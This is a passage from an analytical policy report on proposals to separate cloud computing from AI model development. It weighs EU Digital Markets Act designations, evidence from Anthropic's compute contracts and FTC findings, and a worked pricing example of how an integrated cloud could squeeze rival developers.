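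The companies have made more practical objections. Amazon argued in June that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud and that further rules could deter investment, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). The Data Act does overlap in part with such rules. It gives customers of every cloud provider a right to switch, and it bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027. Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud and its Gemini models, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). The omission is defensible on market share, but it exempts the hyperscaler that owns the most AI chips.

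In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, Max von Thun calls the Commission's preliminary view "a major step in the right direction" and accuses Amazon and Microsoft of exploiting their dominance to trap customers and overcharge them. That accusation goes beyond the Commission's position. The Commission found signs that customers were locked in, but it did not say that either company had abused its power, and it does not have to show abuse to make a designation.

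There is little evidence that Open Markets prompted the investigations. The institute had sent its proposals to the Commission in 2025, but its fullest argument for using the DMA against the hyperscalers appeared in February 2026, three months after the inquiries began. The Commission says it heard from business users, competitors and others. The Dutch competition authority, whose staff joined the investigating team, had published its own study of lock-in and integrated cloud services in 2022. European officials are also uneasy about depending on American suppliers, a concern that owes little to American antimonopoly thought. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) linked the June announcement to that concern.

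#### From preliminary view to decision

Bloomberg reported on 2 October that the Commission planned to designate both services in November, though its sources warned that the date could slip, and it did. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters that designation was coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed it. The preliminary view of June is therefore the last confirmed step. Once the Commission decides, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply, so the duties would not apply before mid-2027.

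### What designation would require

Stan summarises the duties as a ban on favouring one's own products, a requirement to work with rival services, and a right for customers to move their data. The law itself is narrower in places, because its drafters were thinking mainly of app stores, search engines and online shops.

The data rules fit cloud services best. A gatekeeper must let users take their data elsewhere and may not create technical obstacles to switching. It also may not compete with its business customers by using private data they generate on its service. AI Now asked for nearly the same rule in 2025.

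The ban on self-preferencing fits less well. It covers how a gatekeeper ranks its own products against other people's, for example in search results. It might apply to the order in which Amazon lists models in its Bedrock marketplace, but it would be much harder to apply to a cloud company that gave its own AI team the first of a scarce batch of chips, which is the harm AI Now worries about most. The law's closest equivalent to a common carrier rule, a duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access, covers app stores, search engines and social networks. The main interoperability duties concern operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging.

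The third investigation is important because the Commission can extend some duties from one kind of service to another without a new law. If it extended the fair-access duty to cloud computing, AI developers could demand equal terms from AWS and Azure, and the institutes would get most of the conduct rules they want. The Commission expected the investigation to take about 18 months from November 2025, which would put its report in spring 2027.

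Separation is much further away. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules faces fines of up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeated breaches. The Commission can consider a structural remedy, such as the sale of a business, only for "systematic" non-compliance. That normally requires at least three decisions against the same gatekeeper within eight years, then a further investigation showing that the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position. Any remedy must also be proportionate. The Commission's first fines under the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, came more than a year after the duties took effect in March 2024. At that pace, a company that kept breaking the rules could keep its cloud business into the 2030s.

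### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Because the DMA makes separation a last resort, Open Markets also pressed for it in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025. The Commission mainly wanted the act to help the EU at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years by easing obstacles such as slow permits.

Open Markets used the consultation that year to press for its wider plan, which included making the hyperscalers sell their clouds and requiring cloud companies to report their capacity. The reporting requirement would help the Commission triple capacity, since officials can hardly plan an increase without measuring what already exists. The sale would work against that goal, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the few companies that can afford to build data centres on that scale, and they would have less reason to build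 them in Europe if they expected to have to sell them.

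## Whether separation is needed and would work

No hyperscaler has been broken up, so the case for separation rests on indirect evidence. Supporters have to show that owning compute gives a company lasting power over AI, that integrated cloud providers use this power against rival developers, and that rules of conduct would not stop them. Even if they show all three, the harms of a split could outweigh its benefits.

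### Does owning compute bring lasting control?

The leading developers still have to rent enormous amounts of compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on running its models for customers. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion more from cloud companies, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

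Falling training costs help followers more than frontier developers. Followers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A business that does so can rent chips from the cheapest cloud, but it still has to rent them from somebody. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that open models can keep up with models that large companies build into their other products. They cite DocumentDB, a database service that Amazon based on the open-source database MongoDB, as an example of a cloud company profiting from other people's open work.

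The strongest evidence that separation isn't needed is the number of suppliers AI developers have found. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. It will pay Nscale, a newer British cloud company, $45 billion over six years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). It also signed a six-year contract with Volta, which had only just launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*), and plans to buy up to two gigawatts of computing capacity from AMD, an Nvidia competitor (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*). OpenAI, once restricted to Microsoft's cloud, had also turned to CoreWeave and Google by mid-2025 (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*).

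These newer suppliers are smaller and less independent than the list suggests. The Nscale and Volta contracts together equal little more than a tenth of Anthropic's cloud commitments. Nvidia is an investor in CoreWeave, Microsoft and Alphabet are customers, and CoreWeave reportedly provides some of the compute that Google sells to OpenAI.

Two think tanks that oppose the European Commission's plans for AWS and Azure argue that the cloud market is competitive. ITIF (2026) points out that neither service has 40 percent of the market and that both compete with Google, CoreWeave, Oracle and IBM. ICLE's *Brussels Goes Gate-Hunting* (2026) lists falling unit costs, heavy investment and customers' use of several clouds as further signs of competition. But heavy investment is ambiguous evidence, because the need for it also keeps new companies out.

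The market for models offers more direct evidence that owning compute doesn't decide who leads in AI, because the hyperscalers' own models aren't winning. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of each company's share of what businesses spend on access to models. OpenAI had half at the end of 2023. Two years later Anthropic led with 40 percent, followed by OpenAI with 27 and Google with 21. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source, but the lead clearly passed between two companies that rent most of their compute.

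So the hyperscalers seem to have a lasting claim on developers' revenue, but much less influence over which developer succeeds. A developer can hardly operate without at least one of the three, but it may not need any particular one. This matters because a supplier can dictate terms only if the customer has nowhere else to go, or if the other suppliers behave the same way.

Both leading developers are also trying to rent less from cloud companies. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed non-binding letters of intent to lease over a gigawatt of data-centre capacity directly from property developers, and it hoped to secure at least ten gigawatts within a few years, according to 董's *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a Chinese article based on American press reports. These leases would add much less capacity than Anthropic had promised to rent from clouds. If Anthropic and OpenAI can move a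 large part of their work elsewhere when their big cloud contracts expire, without falling behind, AI Now's claim about lasting dependence will look wrong for the largest developers, though it could still be right for small ones.

### From motive to harm

Integrated clouds plainly have a motive to disadvantage rival developers, but there is less evidence that they do so. The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships. Ramzanali cites its findings that hyperscalers gave better prices to their business partners, especially model companies they had invested in, and that one hyperscaler gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips.

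The second finding is close to what AI Now warned about in 2023, but in both cases a partner benefited rather than the cloud company's own model team. Separation would remove the favouritism that comes from ownership only if it also covered minority stakes. It would not remove the favouritism that any cloud company might show its biggest customer.

Ramzanali also found that in August 2025 each hyperscaler offered a leading developer's models as built-in services only if it had a financial stake in the developer. Azure had OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, and Amazon and Google had Anthropic's Claude. Customers could still run almost any model on any cloud with more work. These arrangements restrict choice, but they don't show that cloud companies forced them on developers, who may have accepted exclusivity in return for investment.

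Anthropic's growth is evidence against the claim that integrated clouds routinely deny compute to their rivals. Google sells it enormous amounts of compute even though Claude competes with Gemini. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, rents Anthropic capacity for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). But Anthropic is a special case because its investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026), so its largest suppliers profit when it does well. A developer without such investors may get worse treatment and not report it, because businesses may be afraid to report a platform they depend on, as Narechania and Sitaraman observe. Either side can also cancel the SpaceX contract, which gives a competitor some power over Anthropic's supply.

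The clearest case of a supplier cutting off a customer for competitive reasons involves Anthropic, which has no cloud business. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a popular AI tool for programmers. Ramzanali and Rajan write that less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a second reason to weaken Windsurf, because it sold its own coding tool, Claude Code.

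Windsurf's experience supports the general worry that suppliers act on such motives, but the remedy of separating clouds from models would not have prevented it. AI Now's 2025 proposal to keep model companies out of other AI markets would have stopped Anthropic from competing with Windsurf through Claude Code, but Anthropic would still have had a reason not to help OpenAI.

Better records could settle much of this dispute. A regulator would need to compare the prices and delivery dates that a hyperscaler gave affiliated and unaffiliated developers with similar orders during a chip shortage. The Federal Trade Commission's study covered only the three partnerships, so it provides more information about the developers that cloud companies favoured than about those that lost out.

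### What a split would change: a worked example

An invented example helps show what a split would fix and what it would not. Suppose a cloud company spends 50 to supply the compute needed to serve one customer and sells that compute for 80. A developer buys it, has other costs of 30, and sells the finished AI service for 120. The cloud company also has its own developer, with the same costs.

If a rival developer serves the customer, the cloud company earns 30 by selling the rival compute at a price of 80 when its own cost is 50. If the cloud company serves the customer itself, it receives 120, spends 50 on compute and 30 on everything else, and earns 40. It therefore gains 10 by taking the customer from its rival. One way to do that is to raise the price of compute above 90, so that the rival can't cover its costs.

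| | Integrated cloud | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud's earnings if the rival serves the customer | 30 | 30 |
| Cloud's earnings if its own or former developer does | 40 | 30 |
| Highest compute price a developer can pay | 90 | 90 |
| Lowest price at which the in-house or former in-house developer can serve a new customer | 80 | 110 |

A rule that everyone must pay the same price does not solve this problem by itself. The integrated company could charge both developers 95. The rival would lose 5 on each customer and leave. The in-house developer would also lose 5 on paper, but the company as a whole would still earn 40, because the 95 would be a payment from one part of the company to another. After separation, a price of 95 would drive away both developers, so the cloud could not profitably charge more than 90. It would also have no reason to prefer either developer.

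The cloud company could still charge 90, which would leave both developers with nothing. Separation only removes the motive for favouritism, so preventing overcharging would also require competition between clouds or a limit on prices.

The last row of the table shows how separation can lose a customer. An integrated company can profitably serve a new customer who will pay only 100, because its total cost is 80. The separated developer has to pay 80 for compute alone, so it needs at least 110 and turns the customer away. The separate cloud company could avoid this loss by selling compute for the extra customer at, say, 60, which would leave both companies better off. But Open Markets and Ramzanali want to restrict discounts for individual customers, and such a rule might block the deal.

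The example also faces a more basic objection. If the cloud can charge 90, it earns 40 from the rival, the same as it would earn by serving the customer itself, so it has no need to drive the rival out. If competition keeps the price at 80, the rival can buy from another cloud. The motive to exclude is therefore strongest when a contract or price rule holds the price down and the rival cannot switch clouds quickly. A cloud might also exclude a developer because it expects that developer to become a bigger threat. Both conditions are plausible in a chip shortage, but the argument for separation depends on showing that they are common.

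### Separation compared with rules of conduct

Two of the four main rival proposals include separation. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications, and would add equal-access rules. Their main argument, much like von Thun and Hanley's, is that a ban on ownership is easier to enforce than a rule on behaviour.

Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a similar combination in draft legislation for Congress. The draft would separate rented infrastructure and the platforms on which developers build software from AI models, AI applications and other finished software. The cloud and its former parent could not share staff or directors. Neutrality rules would ban cloud credits and discounts for committed spending, and providers would have to disclose how they allocate scarce supply.

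The other two proposals would not change ownership. Ramzanali and Rajan would require companies that sell access to AI models to give similar customers the same price, speed and quality, with exceptions for fraud, security risks and unlawful use. This would let OpenAI keep ChatGPT but would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf's access to its models. Manganelli's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (2026) proposes "cloud neutrality" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which would require a hyperscaler to supply other software companies on terms no worse than those it gives its own software business. Telecoms regulators already impose such duties on companies that own a network and compete with its users.

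Some of these writers agree with the two institutes, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they discuss each other's drafts. Sarah Myers West of AI Now commented on both proposals that include separation, and Max von Thun of Open Markets commented on the one by Ramzanali and Rajan.

The practical argument for separation is good, but supporters overstate it. A regulator would have to decide which side of the line each of hundreds of cloud products falls on; by Ramzanali's count, AWS alone advertises 356. It would also have to enforce the neutrality rules that both separation proposals include. A separated cloud provider would have less reason to break those rules, so enforcement should be easier, but the regulator would still need to monitor prices and supply.

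Ramzanali also exempts computing that a company uses only for itself, such as Meta's data centres. That simplifies the law, but it would let a hyperscaler keep its models by ending its rental business and using its data centres only for itself. Rivals would then have less compute to rent.

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that such rules are easier to try and to reverse. ICLE argues that the United Kingdom examined Amazon and Microsoft on a fuller record than the Commission's and chose voluntary commitments, and that the EU's Data Act already covers switching between providers. Some lock-in would also remain after a change of ownership. Manganelli describes the systems that control which employees and programs can use which parts of a company's cloud. A customer that changes provider has to rebuild its user directories, roles and permissions, and would have to do so even if the cloud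 had always been independent.

The EU may provide the first real test if it designates AWS and Azure and extends its fair-access duty to them. Auditors could then check whether rival developers get chips on the same terms as Amazon's and Microsoft's own teams. The case for a break-up would be much weaker if rivals got equal terms even during a shortage, and stronger if the companies kept finding ways around the rules, as Microsoft did with its promise on web browsers.

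### Chip design and money for data centres

Google can design its TPUs, data centres and Gemini to suit one another, and a split might end some of that cooperation. The loss may be limited, because Google also works closely with Anthropic, a developer it does not own. Anthropic plans to use TPUs in the data centres it leases and has agreed to buy $20 billion worth of them from Broadcom, which helps to design them, according to 董. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips, InterCapital reports. Contracts can evidently support cooperation on a very large scale, but these deals do not prove that an outside customer gets as much from the chips as an in-house team would, and Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic.

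The case for keeping chips and cloud together is stronger, since a cloud company has to fit its chips into its own data centers and networks. Narechania and Sitaraman would let one company own both if regulators thought it desirable, and would draw the dividing line above those two layers. Their version would let Google's and Amazon's chips keep competing with Nvidia's, while AI Now's 2023 plan put that competition at risk.

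Money is a bigger concern. An independent AWS could probably pay for many of its own data centres, because it earned about 60 percent of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025. Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain from a split, partly because some customers dislike buying cloud services from a competitor. But much of the commentary behind that claim dates from 2018 to 2022, before cloud companies needed so much capital for AI.

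Developers could find it harder to raise money, especially if governments also banned hyperscalers from investing in them, as AI Now proposes. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to InterCapital. 董 reports that Google was discussing whether to guarantee Anthropic's data-centre leases because Anthropic lacked the credit rating to borrow cheaply, and that Nvidia was discussing a similar guarantee for a planned OpenAI site in Ohio. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* asks how far Anthropic will rely on hyperscalers "as a bank".

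This kind of finance ties developers to their suppliers, which the two institutes object to, but it also pays for data centres that might not exist otherwise. The largest developers could probably manage without it now. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that before its stock market listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A new developer has no such reserves, so a ban on hyperscaler investment might protect Anthropic and OpenAI from new competitors.

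Investment does not always bring formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its non-voting shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners". A hyperscaler with such shares would have to get its influence from supply contracts, which separation would not cancel.

### Would separation slow the race?

AI Now expects separation to reduce the pressure to release products too early. The behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against this, because neither owns a large cloud business and both have raced at least as hard as Google. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not slow development on its own. A month after the filing, however, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It can evidently slow down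 alone for a short time, and it did so without any change in who owned its computing power.

Renting compute can even add to the pressure. Anthropic has to pay for much of the capacity it has contracted for regardless of demand, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In a passage Kahn quotes, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". If Google had to sell its cloud and rent compute for Gemini, it might sign similar contracts and face similar pressure.

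AI Now could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic race partly because hyperscalers finance them. For example, up to $20 billion of Amazon's new investment in Anthropic depends on unspecified milestones, and a milestone that rewarded fast growth would encourage early releases. But this is a stronger argument for limiting investment than for the sale of a cloud business. Internal records of why companies moved release dates, and who asked them to, would be much better evidence than either side has now.
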